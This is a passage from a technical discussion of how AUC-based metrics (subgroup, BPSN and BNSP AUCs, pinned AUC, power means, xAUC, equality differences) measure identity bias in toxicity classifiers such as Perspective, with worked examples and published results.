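Suppose one classifier has an AUC of 0.97 on every kind of pair. A second classifier gives much higher scores to harmless comments about the group, which lowers its AUC on the third kind of pair to 0.43. In those pairs, the harmless comment about the group outranks the abusive comment about something else more often than not. But they make up only 1.47% of all pairs, so the overall AUC falls by 0.0147 × 0.54, or about 0.008, from 0.970 to 0.962.

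A value as low as 0.43 is realistic, since Borkan and colleagues measured it for the first version of Perspective on template sentences containing the word "homosexual".

The loss of 0.008 assumes that the scores of abusive comments about the group stay the same. A classifier that has learned to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse usually raises those scores too, which improves the ranking in the second row of the table. If the AUC there rises from 0.97 to 1, the overall AUC regains 0.002, and the net loss is 0.006. A weaker classifier has more room to improve on those pairs. If its AUC there rises from 0.85 to 0.97, the gain almost exactly cancels the loss of 0.008, so the overall AUC barely changes.

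The trade is this favourable because the second row has 4.5 times as many pairs as the third. That ratio equals the odds of abuse in the subgroup (56 to 144) divided by the odds in the background (784 to 9,016). So the more often comments about a group are abusive, the more a classifier can gain in overall AUC by giving high scores to anything that mentions the group.

Pairs within the subgroup barely affect the overall AUC. If the classifier could not tell abusive comments about the group from harmless ones, its AUC on those pairs would be 0.5 instead of 0.97, but the overall AUC would fall by only 0.0005. Measures that average over single comments give a small group more weight. Sudjianto and Liu contrast the AUC with one such measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The subgroup would still contribute only 2% of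 the Brier score, though that is about twenty times the weight that the AUC gives to pairs within the subgroup.

A high overall AUC does not rule out a very low AUC on one kind of pair. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study programs that check the output of AI systems, and they prove a bound that also applies here. If the overall AUC is above 0.5 and a kind of pair makes up no more than 1 − AUC of the total, its own AUC could be anything from 0 to 1. With an overall AUC of 0.962, that limit is 3.8% of the pairs. Pairs of a harmless subgroup comment and an abusive background comment make up only 1.5%, so the classifier could rank every one of them wrongly. Even an overall AUC of 0.99 would allow an AUC as low as 0.32 on these pairs.

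### Only the order of the scores counts

AUC depends on which of two texts scores higher, not on how much higher. If we halved every score in the earlier seven-comment example, the AUC would still be 11/12, but a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anything. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises AUC because it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

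Halving every score leaves the overall ranking unchanged. Halving only one group's scores can change the overall ranking, but it does not change that group's own AUC. Sudjianto and Liu give a toy example of six scores in two groups, which we can treat as scores for comments. In group 1, two abusive comments score 0.9 and 0.8 and a harmless one scores 0.4. In group 2, an abusive comment scores 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The AUC is 1 for group 1, 0.5 for group 2, and 8/9 (0.889) overall.

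Adding 0.25 to every score in group 2 doesn't change the order within either group, so each group's own AUC stays the same. But the harmless comment that scored 0.7 now scores 0.95, which puts it above both abusive comments in group 1. The overall AUC falls to 6/9, or 0.667.

Dixon and colleagues made the same point with a larger simulation. They generated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short", and gave both toxic and harmless comments with "short" much higher scores than their counterparts in the other two groups. The AUC was 0.93 within each group, so comparing the groups' AUCs would have shown no difference. On the combined data the AUC was 0.79, because many harmless comments with "short" scored higher than toxic comments from the other groups. If the groups are equal in size and toxicity, a third of the toxic-harmless pairs come from the same group, and the AUC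 on the remaining pairs must average about 0.72.

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct an extreme case of how low the overall AUC (also abbreviated AUROC) can go when every group's own AUC is perfect. It has *K* groups of equal size, and half of the examples in each are positive, which here would mean abusive. Within each group, every abusive comment scores above every harmless one. But every comment about group 2 scores above every comment about group 1, every comment about group 3 scores above all of those, and so on.

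Two comments drawn at random come from the same group with probability 1/*K*, and then the order is right. If they come from different groups, the abusive one is equally likely to be in the higher or the lower group, so the order is right half the time. Together,

AUC = 1/*K* + ½(1 − 1/*K*) = ½ + 1/(2*K*).

For two groups this is 0.75, the minimum worked out above for the gender templates. It falls to 0.55 for ten groups and to 0.51 for fifty, barely better than chance. Group sizes also make a large difference. With two groups that make up 98% and 2% of the comments, the same construction gives an overall AUC of 0.98.

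Comparing the groups' own AUCs can also miss differences in real data. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, to score people by how likely they were not to reoffend. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which suggests that the model worked slightly better for Black defendants. But when they compared defendants across the two groups, a Black defendant who did not reoffend scored as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently in only 60.4% of pairs, compared with 81.3% when the races were swapped.

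*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in predictions of heart disease. The model's AUC was 0.781 among Hispanic patients and 0.777 among other patients. Adding pairs with one patient from the group and one from outside it changed the AUC to 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for other patients. For patients with public insurance, adding such pairs made the model look better, raising the AUC from 0.676 to 0.825.

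A gap between the crossed pairs does not prove that the model is at fault. Kallus and Zhou note that when base rates differ, calling the gap unfair assumes that a random innocent person from either group should face a similar risk of being ranked wrongly. Similarly, if 28% of comments about one group are abusive and 8% of other comments are, there is some statistical reason to score an ambiguous comment higher when it mentions the group. That reason barely applies to a sentence like "I am a gay man", because there is little doubt that it is not abusive.

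### When the mix of groups changes

A forum for gay men contains far more comments about gay people than a news site does, so the four kinds of pair occur in different proportions. A classifier's overall AUC can therefore differ between the two sites even if it ranks each kind of pair equally well on both. The difference in proportions can also change which of two classifiers has the higher overall AUC.

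Suppose there are two groups, and half of the comments about each are abusive. Classifier 1 has an AUC of 0.97 within each group but averages 0.85 on crossed pairs, in which the abusive comment is about one group and the non-abusive comment is about the other. Classifier 2 has 0.95 on every kind of pair. When the smaller group makes up 2% of the comments, about 4% of the pairs are crossed, and classifier 1 has the higher overall AUC, 0.965 to 0.950. When the groups are equal in size, half of the pairs are crossed, and classifier 2 is ahead by 0.95 to 0.91. Classifier 2 overtakes classifier 1 when the smaller group reaches about 9% of the comments, even though classifier 1 is still better within both groups.

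Movahhedrad and colleagues study this problem in general. They hold the scores and labels within each group fixed and change only the groups' shares. Their formula for the difference between two scoring methods' AUCs is

difference = Σ *q*ᵍ*q*ʰ*B*ᵍʰ / *p*(1 − *p*),

where the superscripts are labels for groups and not powers, and the sum runs over all combinations of groups g and h. The shares of the two groups are *q*ᵍ and *q*ʰ, and *p* is the share of positive examples in the whole mix. *B*ᵍʰ measures how much better the first method ranks pairs that combine the two groups, and it takes account of how common positive examples are in each. The numerator is a quadratic form, meaning that every term multiplies two shares, because every pair consists of two examples.

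A method can win within every group and still lose overall. A win within group g makes *B*ᵍᵍ positive, but it does not constrain the formula's terms that combine different groups. For two groups, the first method is at least as good in every mix only if it does not lose within either group and *B*¹² is at least −√(*B*¹¹*B*²²), which limits how much worse it can be on the crossed pairs.

Checking every mix of two groups is not always enough either. If the construction with perfect separation within each group has three groups, and a rival method has an AUC of 17/24 (about 0.708) on every mix, the first method has the higher AUC in each single group, where its AUC is 1, and in every mix of two groups, where its AUC is at least 0.75. But when all three groups are equally common, its AUC is 0.667, below the rival's.

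Movahhedrad and colleagues tested whether such reversals occur in practice, using 11,019 answers that the language model Stable LM 2 12B gave on four question-answering tasks. They treated each task as a group and compared 35 methods for estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong, giving 595 pairs of methods. In the half of the data held out for confirmation, one method beat the other within all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of those pairs, some mix of the tasks reversed the result.

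These are not abuse data, so the count does not measure how often abuse classifiers would swap ranks. It also includes a reversal if any mix produced it, even if that mix would be unlikely in use. The result also depended on how the answers were marked. Of 62 such reversals in the first half of the data, only 13 appeared again in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer. In a separate test with an image classifier and four families of image corruption, 15 of 18 comparisons had the same winner in every family, and that winner also won in every mix.

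The 66 reversals came from differences in scale between the tasks. Movahhedrad and colleagues used the first half of the data to convert each method's scores into ranks within each task, which gave the scores roughly the same distribution across tasks and removed all 66 reversals. They also prove that if each method's scores have exactly the same distribution in every group, a method that wins in every group also wins in every mix of the groups.

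Applied to abusive language, this remedy would put the same proportion of comments about each group above any threshold, even if 28% of the comments about one group are abusive and only 8% of those about another. The system would then have to miss abuse of the first group, flag harmless comments about the second, or both. Movahhedrad and colleagues themselves warn that alignment can discard useful information about risk.

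### Missing cases and averaged cases

A classifier can have a high AUC and still fail on some texts, either because the test set doesn't include such texts or because the AUC averages them with many others that the classifier handles well.

The remedy that Dixon and colleagues tried shows what a change of test data can do. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen so that the most over-represented identity terms would no longer be toxic unusually often. As a control, they trained other networks with the same number of random passages. They tested all of them on the held-out comments and on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, and averaged ten training runs:

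| Training data | AUC on held-out comments | AUC on templates |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With chosen passages | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The remedy appears to lower AUC by 0.001 on the held-out comments, but it raises AUC by 0.008 on the templates. Harmless sentences with identity terms, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", are common in the templates and rare in the held-out comments.

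But a single AUC over the templates can still hide a failure on one identity term. The set covers about 50 terms in equal numbers, so each appears in about 2% of the sentences. Pairs that compare a harmless sentence containing one particular term with a toxic sentence containing any other term also make up about 2% of all pairs. If a classifier had an AUC of 0.43 on those pairs and were perfect on the rest, its AUC on the whole template set would still be about 0.99, even though the set includes the sentences needed to detect the failure.

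If the test set contains enough comments of each kind, calculating a separate AUC for each of the four kinds of pair is enough, and Borkan and colleagues built a set of named metrics on this idea. But the Wikipedia test set has only about six comments with the word "transgender", which is too few to give a reliable answer however the data is divided, so someone has to collect or write more.

The overall AUC becomes much more sensitive when the test set contains more of the relevant comments. Consider the classifier from the worked example again, with an AUC of 0.43 on harmless subgroup comments set against abusive background comments and 0.97 on every other kind of pair:

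| Subgroup's share of comments | Abusive comments in subgroup and background | Share of pairs with the low AUC | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% and 8% | 1.5% | 0.962 |
| 10% | 28% and 8% | 5.8% | 0.939 |
| 50% | 28% and 8% | 9.8% | 0.917 |
| 50% | 50% and 50% | 25% | 0.835 |

Someone expecting an AUC of 0.97 would notice a result of 0.835. On a test set built like the last row, with reliable labels and a realistic range of contexts, a high overall AUC would be good evidence that the classifier ranks abusive comments above harmless ones both within each group and across the two. It would not show that the scores work at any particular threshold. A low overall AUC would be a warning, but as Dixon and colleagues point out, it can have many causes and does not identify the groups that suffer most.

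AUC needs no threshold. According to a theorem in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, it can also be read as accuracy averaged over different shares of positive cases, but the model's own scores determine which shares count most. In medicine, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and still recommends AUC as essential, together with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the scores for each outcome.

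*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally a better measure than AUC when positive cases are rare, as they are in abuse data. This curve plots the share of flagged texts that are abusive against the share of abusive texts that the system catches. The area under it can also unduly favour improvements in groups with more positive labels. A team that used it to choose an abuse classifier could therefore end up favouring improvements on comments about the most heavily attacked groups over those about groups that people attack less often.

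## AUC measured separately for each identity group

An AUC calculated only on comments about one group does not measure whether harmless comments about that group score higher than abuse of other people. Researchers at Jigsaw, and later elsewhere, tried several ways of comparing a group with the rest of the data. The first attempt failed because it still combined different kinds of pairs of harmless and abusive comments into one average.

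### Pinned AUC

To get the pinned AUC of an identity term, Dixon and colleagues took the comments containing the term, added an equal number of comments sampled from the whole dataset, and calculated the ordinary AUC on the mixture:

pAUCₜ = AUC(s(Dₜ) + s(D)), with |s(Dₜ)| = |s(D)|.

Here D is the whole dataset, Dₜ is the part of it that contains the term t, and s is a random sample. The term appears in half of the mixture, however rare it is in the dataset. In the simulation with "tall", "average" and "short" comments, each group's own AUC was 0.93. The pinned AUC was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short", the group with the inflated scores.

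Dixon and colleagues then used pinned AUC to judge their remedy, the 4,620 added passages from Wikipedia articles. They chose the passages by length as well as by term, because the imbalance was worst in short comments. They added up the absolute differences between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC on the templates. The sum was 6.37 for the original networks, 6.84 for the control networks trained with random passages and 4.07 for those trained with the chosen passages. These sums must cover all ten training runs, since the matching sum for false-positive rates is 74, and each of the roughly 50 terms can contribute at most 1 per run. The average difference per term and run therefore fell from about 0.013 to 0.008, while the AUC on held-out comments hardly changed.

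In 2019 all five inventors of pinned AUC, together with Daniel Borkan, advised against using it on unbalanced data. The template set contains 1,514 sentences with the word "gay", half of them toxic. Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless ones at random, which left 1,136 sentences, two thirds of them toxic. They scored both sets with the same classifier, the first version of Perspective. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, averaged over 100 such deletions.

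The average rose because the deletion changed the weighting of the four kinds of pair. In the balanced set, each kind makes up a quarter of the total. After the deletion, pairs of a harmless "gay" sentence and a toxic sentence about someone else fall to 17%, while pairs of a toxic "gay" sentence and a harmless sentence about someone else rise to 34%. Perspective did badly on the first kind and almost perfectly on the second. Real comments already have this imbalance, and pinned AUC becomes less sensitive to false alarms about a group as the share of abusive comments about it rises. If 28% of the comments about a group are abusive and 8% of the others are, the first kind of pair, which reveals inflated scores for the group, makes up only 10% of the pairs in pinned AUC.

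### Three AUCs and two gaps

Borkan and colleagues replaced the average with separate scores for three of the four parts of the AUC, and added two measures that compare comments with the same label. In the measures' names, "positive" means abusive and "negative" means harmless.

| Metric | What it compares | Ideal value | What a bad value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Abusive and harmless comments about the group | 1 | The classifier cannot tell the two apart |
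| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Abusive background comments and harmless comments about the group | 1 | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background comments and abusive comments about the group | 1 | Abuse of the group scores too low |
| Positive average equality gap | Abusive comments about the group and abusive background comments | 0 | Abuse of the group scores higher or lower than other abuse |
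| Negative average equality gap | Harmless comments about the group and harmless background comments | 0 | Harmless comments about the group score higher or lower than other harmless comments |

The gaps come from the formula

gap = ½ − P(a random background comment outscores a random comment about the group),

where both comments are abusive for the positive gap and both are harmless for the negative one. The result lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it is above zero when the group gets the higher scores. Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as an area. At every threshold, they plot the share of abusive comments caught in the group against the share caught in the background, and measure the area between this curve and the diagonal. As printed, that integral has the opposite sign from the formula above, which is the one their results follow.

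Suppose two abusive background comments score 0.9 and 0.7, and two harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.1. Among comments about a group, two abusive ones score 0.95 and 0.8, and two harmless ones score 0.75 and 0.4. The subgroup AUC is 1 because both abusive comments about the group outscore both harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC is 0.75 because one of the four pairs is ranked wrongly: the harmless comment about the group at 0.75 outscores the abusive background comment at 0.7. The negative gap is 0.5, its maximum, because both harmless comments about the group outscore both harmless background comments. The positive gap is 0.25.

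Since each AUC covers only one kind of pair, deleting harmless comments at random no longer shifts it systematically, but changing the kind of comment still does. A classifier will more easily rank background abuse above harmless comments about the group when that abuse is mostly blatant than when it is mild, so BPSN AUCs from different datasets are hard to compare.

### Seven simulated cases

To show which metric reacts to which fault, Borkan and colleagues simulated seven sets of scores for a group and its background:

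| Case | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Scores slightly higher for the group | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B. Scores much higher for the group | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C. As B, with mostly abusive comments in the group | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D. Scores much lower for the group | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
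| E. Poor separation within the group | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| F. Wider spread of scores, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G. Wider spread of scores, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Pinned AUC failed the test in Case C, but the imbalance there does not affect the metrics in this section. Cases A and B show why the gaps and the AUCs are both useful. In Case A, the shift moves at most a few harmless comments above abusive ones, so only the gaps change clearly. In Case B, the gaps have reached their limit of 0.5, so a larger shift could not raise them but could still lower the BPSN AUC.

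None of the five metrics detects case F. The group's scores are more spread out than the background's, but they centre on the same values, and the abusive and harmless scores don't overlap. Half of the harmless comments about the group score above the typical harmless background comment and half score below it, so the negative gap is about zero. But the spread can matter. If harmless comments about the group score anywhere from 0.1 to 0.45, and other harmless comments score between 0.25 and 0.3, a site with a threshold of 0.4 removes harmless comments only about this group, while a site with a threshold of 0.5 removes no harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues say that whether F counts as bias depends on the use, and that anyone who thinks it does needs more sensitive metrics.

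### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues applied the metrics to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model and to the sixth, whose training data included harmless text chosen with Dixon's method. On the 77,000 template sentences, the subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for every term they list, in both versions. The BPSN AUC was far lower for some terms:

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative gap, first version | Negative gap, sixth version |
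|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In 98% of pairs, the first version gave an insult containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence containing the word. But it usually scored harmless sentences containing the word higher than toxic sentences about someone else.

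The retraining fixed most of these errors but did less to reduce the negative gaps. For "gay", the gap went from 0.48 to 0.47, so a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless sentence about another group 97% of the time, down from 98%. Scores for harmless "gay" sentences had dropped below those of most toxic sentences, but they were still at the top of the harmless ones. For "bisexual", "queer" and "black", the gap grew. This may make no difference on a site that deletes only comments with very high scores, but a moderator working through a queue sorted by score would still see harmless "gay" comments before nearly all the other harmless ones.

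The first version made the opposite error with "straight". It tended to give abuse of straight people low scores, so the term's BNSP AUC was 0.94, the lowest in the list. This rose to 0.98 in the sixth version.

As with the gender templates, every sentence contains an identity term, so raising a classifier's scores equally for all the terms would not change the results.

### What real comments added

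On Civil Comments, the results were worse and varied more between groups than on the templates. *Conversation—AI*, Vasserman's slides on the same work, describes "real improvement" on synthetic data and "mixed results" on real data. The same groups fared worst in both kinds of test. Bias towards toxicity was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people, and weakest for comments about men, Christians and Asian people.

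The improvement depended heavily on comment length. For comments under 100 characters, the first version's scores for harmless and toxic comments about gay people overlapped almost entirely, and the sixth version was clearly better at separating them. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. This pattern fits the remedy, since most of the harmless text it added was short. Performance did not improve, even on short comments, for groups about whom the remedy added no harmless text, such as Black and Asian people.

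The pattern of the gaps also differs between the templates and real comments. On the templates, both gaps for "gay" are well above zero, as in case B, where the classifier moves all of a group's scores up. On real comments, the negative gap tends to be above zero and the positive gap below it, as in case E. Harmless comments about a group then score higher than other harmless comments, while abusive ones score lower than other abusive comments. Adding harmless text to the training data can correct an upward shift, but it is less clear that this would help a classifier that cannot separate harmless comments from abusive ones. The comments themselves may also be harder to classify. An argument about religion or race can be hostile without containing an insult, and the five metrics do not show whether the difficulty lies in the classifier or in the texts.

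### One score for a competition

In 2019 Jigsaw ran a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build a toxicity classifier with less identity bias. Contestants got the 1.8 million comments of Civil Comments for training, and TensorFlow's *jigsaw unintended bias* lists two test sets of 97,320 comments each. A competition needs a single ranking, so the organisers put back together what Borkan and colleagues had taken apart, with different weights. As Khan (2023), in *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization*, writes it out, the score was a weighted sum with four equal weights:

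score = ¼ AUC + ¼ M(subgroup AUCs) + ¼ M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ M(BNSP AUCs).

M is a power mean over nine identities:

M(m₁, …, m₉) = ((m₁ᵖ + … + m₉ᵖ) / 9)^(1/p), with p = −5.

A negative power gives low values more influence. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.75, the ordinary mean is 0.928 and the power mean is 0.908. A small improvement for the ninth group raises the power mean about four times as much as the same improvement for any other group. The power mean is still far above the 0.75 that the classifier would get if it were scored by its worst group.

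With the other two group means unchanged, that one weak group lowers the final score by about 0.010. In a later copy of the standings, CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019), fourth place has 0.947 and 628th has 0.936, so a drop of that size would have moved a leading team down hundreds of places. The score also gave each of the nine groups the same weight, although the data contain about six times as many comments about men as about gay people. According to Vasserman, more than 3,000 teams took part, and the winners used BERT models and gave extra weight to some training comments depending on the identities they mention.

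*Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) compared ten models on the competition data by their overall AUC and the power mean of their subgroup AUCs. A convolutional network and a bidirectional GRU had almost the same overall AUC, 0.9635 and 0.9637, but their power means were 0.921 and 0.932. A network that learned to predict both a comment's toxicity and the identities in it scored highest on both measures, with an overall AUC of 0.971 and a power mean of 0.941. Vaidya and colleagues also tripled the training weight of harmless comments that mention an identity.

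But a composite score of 0.937 does not show which group the classifier performs badly on, or in which direction it errs. The composite also does not cover every group for which earlier work had found problems. Transgender people, for instance, are not among the nine identities, even though Dixon and colleagues had found "transgender" over-represented in toxic comments.

OpenAI's mlebench, a benchmark for AI agents that do machine-learning work, includes this competition, but its scoring code rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating any AUC. On the seven comments from the first section, rounding reduces the AUC from 0.917 to 0.708. The lower figure is the average of the share of abusive comments caught (2/3) and the share of harmless comments passed (3/4) at a threshold of 0.5. An agent's result in this benchmark therefore depends on that threshold and isn't comparable with the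 2019 standings.

Researchers kept using the group AUCs and their power means after the competition. The organisers of a contest on detecting misogyny in Italian tweets adopted the group AUCs, as AMI EVALITA 2020's *Evaluation Metrics* sets out, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) reports all three power means for a hate-speech classifier. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses the power means to check whether storing a language model's parameters at lower precision to save memory makes the model more biased.

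### xAUC and the AUC gap

Also in 2019, Kallus and Zhou defined the crossed AUCs while studying how risk scores rank people. Their xAUC(a, b) is the probability that a random positive example from group a scores above a random negative example from group b. If abusive comments are the positive examples, the BPSN AUC is xAUC(background, subgroup) and the BNSP AUC is xAUC(subgroup, background).

Kallus and Zhou measure disparity as the difference between the two AUCs. For "homosexual", the difference is 0.57 (1.0 − 0.43) in the first version of Perspective and 0.09 in the sixth. A difference of zero doesn't guarantee that a classifier performs well, since both AUCs could be equally low.

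Kallus and Zhou also offer a version that compares one group with everybody. In COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants, a random person who did not reoffend ranks as safer than a random Black reoffender 76.6% of the time, and safer than a random white reoffender 64.1% of the time. In the opposite comparison, a random Black defendant who did not reoffend ranks as safer than a random reoffender 69.8% of the time, and a white one 78.1%. The first difference is larger, and they conclude that much of the disparity comes from white reoffenders being ranked as too safe. Training the model to optimise the ranking directly gave crossed AUCs of 0.599 and 0.827, no closer together than before.

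The most useful addition for moderation may be a breakdown by individual comment. For each harmless comment about a group, one can calculate the share of abusive background comments that score higher. The BPSN AUC is the average of these shares. An average of 0.9 could mean that every harmless comment outscores a tenth of the abusive ones, or that a tenth of the harmless comments outscore all the abusive ones and the rest outscore none. A list of the shares shows which is the case and which comments to review.

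The AUC gap is a simpler measure, which Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023) define in *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* as the highest subgroup AUC minus the lowest. They recommend it to teams that build educational software. It works for any number of groups, including combinations such as gender and race. But it uses only comparisons within groups, so it cannot detect a group whose scores are all too high. Across Borkan and colleagues' listed template terms, the first version of Perspective has an AUC gap of only 0.02, while its BPSN AUCs range from 0.43 to 1.0. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses an AUC gap as its main fairness measure but warns that a remedy could reduce the gap while producing more false negatives.

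### Identity labels and small groups

All of these metrics require labels showing which groups each comment mentions. Borkan and colleagues had raters add these labels, but this is expensive, and about three quarters of the comments in Civil Comments have no identity labels. Vaidya and colleagues trained a second classifier to fill in the missing labels for training, which introduces that classifier's errors. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) tested the effect of such errors by flipping up to half of the group labels in the training data for income prediction and deepfake detection. The noisier the labels, the further the groups' AUCs moved from the overall AUC, even with training methods designed to keep them close.

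Raters could choose only from a fixed list of identities, so the metrics don't cover groups outside it. Even listed groups can have too little data to measure. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000 others. The test set had fewer than 50 comments each for Hindus and atheists, so Surana left both groups out. For four of the eight remaining groups, it had too few toxic comments to calculate a BNSP AUC.

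| Group | Comments in the test set | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 146 | 0.756 | 0.764 | – |
| White | 276 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.848 | 0.801 | – |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.868 | 0.823 | – |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.885 | 0.850 | – |
| Male | 506 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.964 |
| Female | 566 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.951 |

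The overall AUC was 0.940, well above most of the subgroup and BPSN values. The order of the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. About 20% of the comments about Black people in the full dataset are toxic, which would mean roughly 29 in this test set. With so few toxic comments, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.86 for the subgroup AUC of 0.756, wide enough to include the values for white, gay and lesbian people. A power mean makes the problem worse, because an AUC that is too low by chance lowers the result more than one that is too high by chance raises it.

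The toxicity labels are another weak point. Borkan and colleagues state that their metrics assume reliable labels. Surana's classifier gave 0.88 to a comment about "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville", one of its highest scores for a comment labelled harmless. Raters may have had good reasons to call the comment harmless, but the classifier has hardly mistaken a neutral mention of white people for abuse.

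Surana also tested the kind of remedy that had won the Kaggle competition, giving more weight in training to rare combinations of identity and label. The BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups. The BNSP AUC fell for every group where Surana could measure it, for example from 0.948 to 0.830 for comments about white people, and the subgroup AUCs stayed about the same. The remedy had changed how the groups ranked against the background without making the classifier better at judging comments about any of them. It also had an effect that no AUC reveals:

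| Group | BPSN AUC, ordinary training | BPSN AUC, weighted training | Harmless comments scoring above 0.9, ordinary training | Harmless comments scoring above 0.9, weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| Muslim | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Under weighted training, most harmless comments about these groups got lower scores, which put many pairs in the right order and raised the BPSN AUC. But a minority got scores close to 1 instead. A site that deletes everything above 0.9 would have removed about one harmless comment about white people under ordinary training and about twenty under weighted training. The site might choose a different threshold for the new classifier, but the BPSN AUC doesn't help in choosing one.

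When Surana ran the ordinary classifier on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, the overall AUC dropped to 0.564 and the BPSN AUCs to around 0.5. Surana had labelled posts that are offensive but not hateful as negative examples, so a classifier trained to detect toxicity would rank many of them above hateful posts, which AUC counts as errors. Because the overall result is so close to chance, the group AUCs do not show whether the classifier treats any group differently.

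The choice of group still matters with large language models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families to detect hate speech while playing political roles, from the libertarian left to the authoritarian right. The role had only a modest effect on the results compared with the size of the model and the group the text was about.

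## Error rates, precision and calibration at a working threshold

A platform that removes posts automatically usually applies the same threshold to every post. Its staff choose that threshold on data in which most posts don't mention any particular group. A group's own AUC doesn't show whether the threshold works for posts about that group. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021), a collection of benchmarks whose test data differ from their training data, warns that comparing groups by their own AUCs assumes that the classifier could have a separate threshold for each group.

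### Equality differences

Dixon and colleagues measured unequal treatment at a threshold with two sums, one for each kind of error:

false-positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

false-negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

The false-positive sum adds up |FPR − FPRₜ| over all identity terms t, and the false-negative sum adds up |FNR − FNRₜ|. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates on the whole test set, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on texts that contain t. Both sums are zero if every term has the same error rates as the whole set. The sums grow with the number of terms, so averages are easier to interpret. Dixon's team got a false-positive sum of 74 across ten networks and about 50 terms, which averages about 0.15 per term for each network. With two groups of equal size, as in Park and colleagues' gender experiment, the overall rate is midway between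 the groups' rates, so the sum equals the gap between them.

The result depends on the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless comments about a group are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9, and those of other harmless comments between 0 and 0.5:

| Threshold | Harmless comments about the group flagged | Other harmless comments flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 80% | 20 |
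| 0.3 | 86% | 40% | 46 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0% | 57 |
| 0.7 | 29% | 0% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The classifier and all its AUCs are the same in every row. A team could halve the gap by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, but it would then miss more abuse. Treatment can also become less equal as the gap shrinks. At 0.3, harmless comments about the group are about twice as likely to be flagged as other harmless comments. At 0.7 the gap is smaller, but all the false positives are about the group. Comparing two classifiers at 0.5 can therefore mislead, because that threshold may be strict for one and lenient for the other. The comparison is fairer if each threshold is set to give the same overall false-positive rate.

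### Precision when abuse is rare

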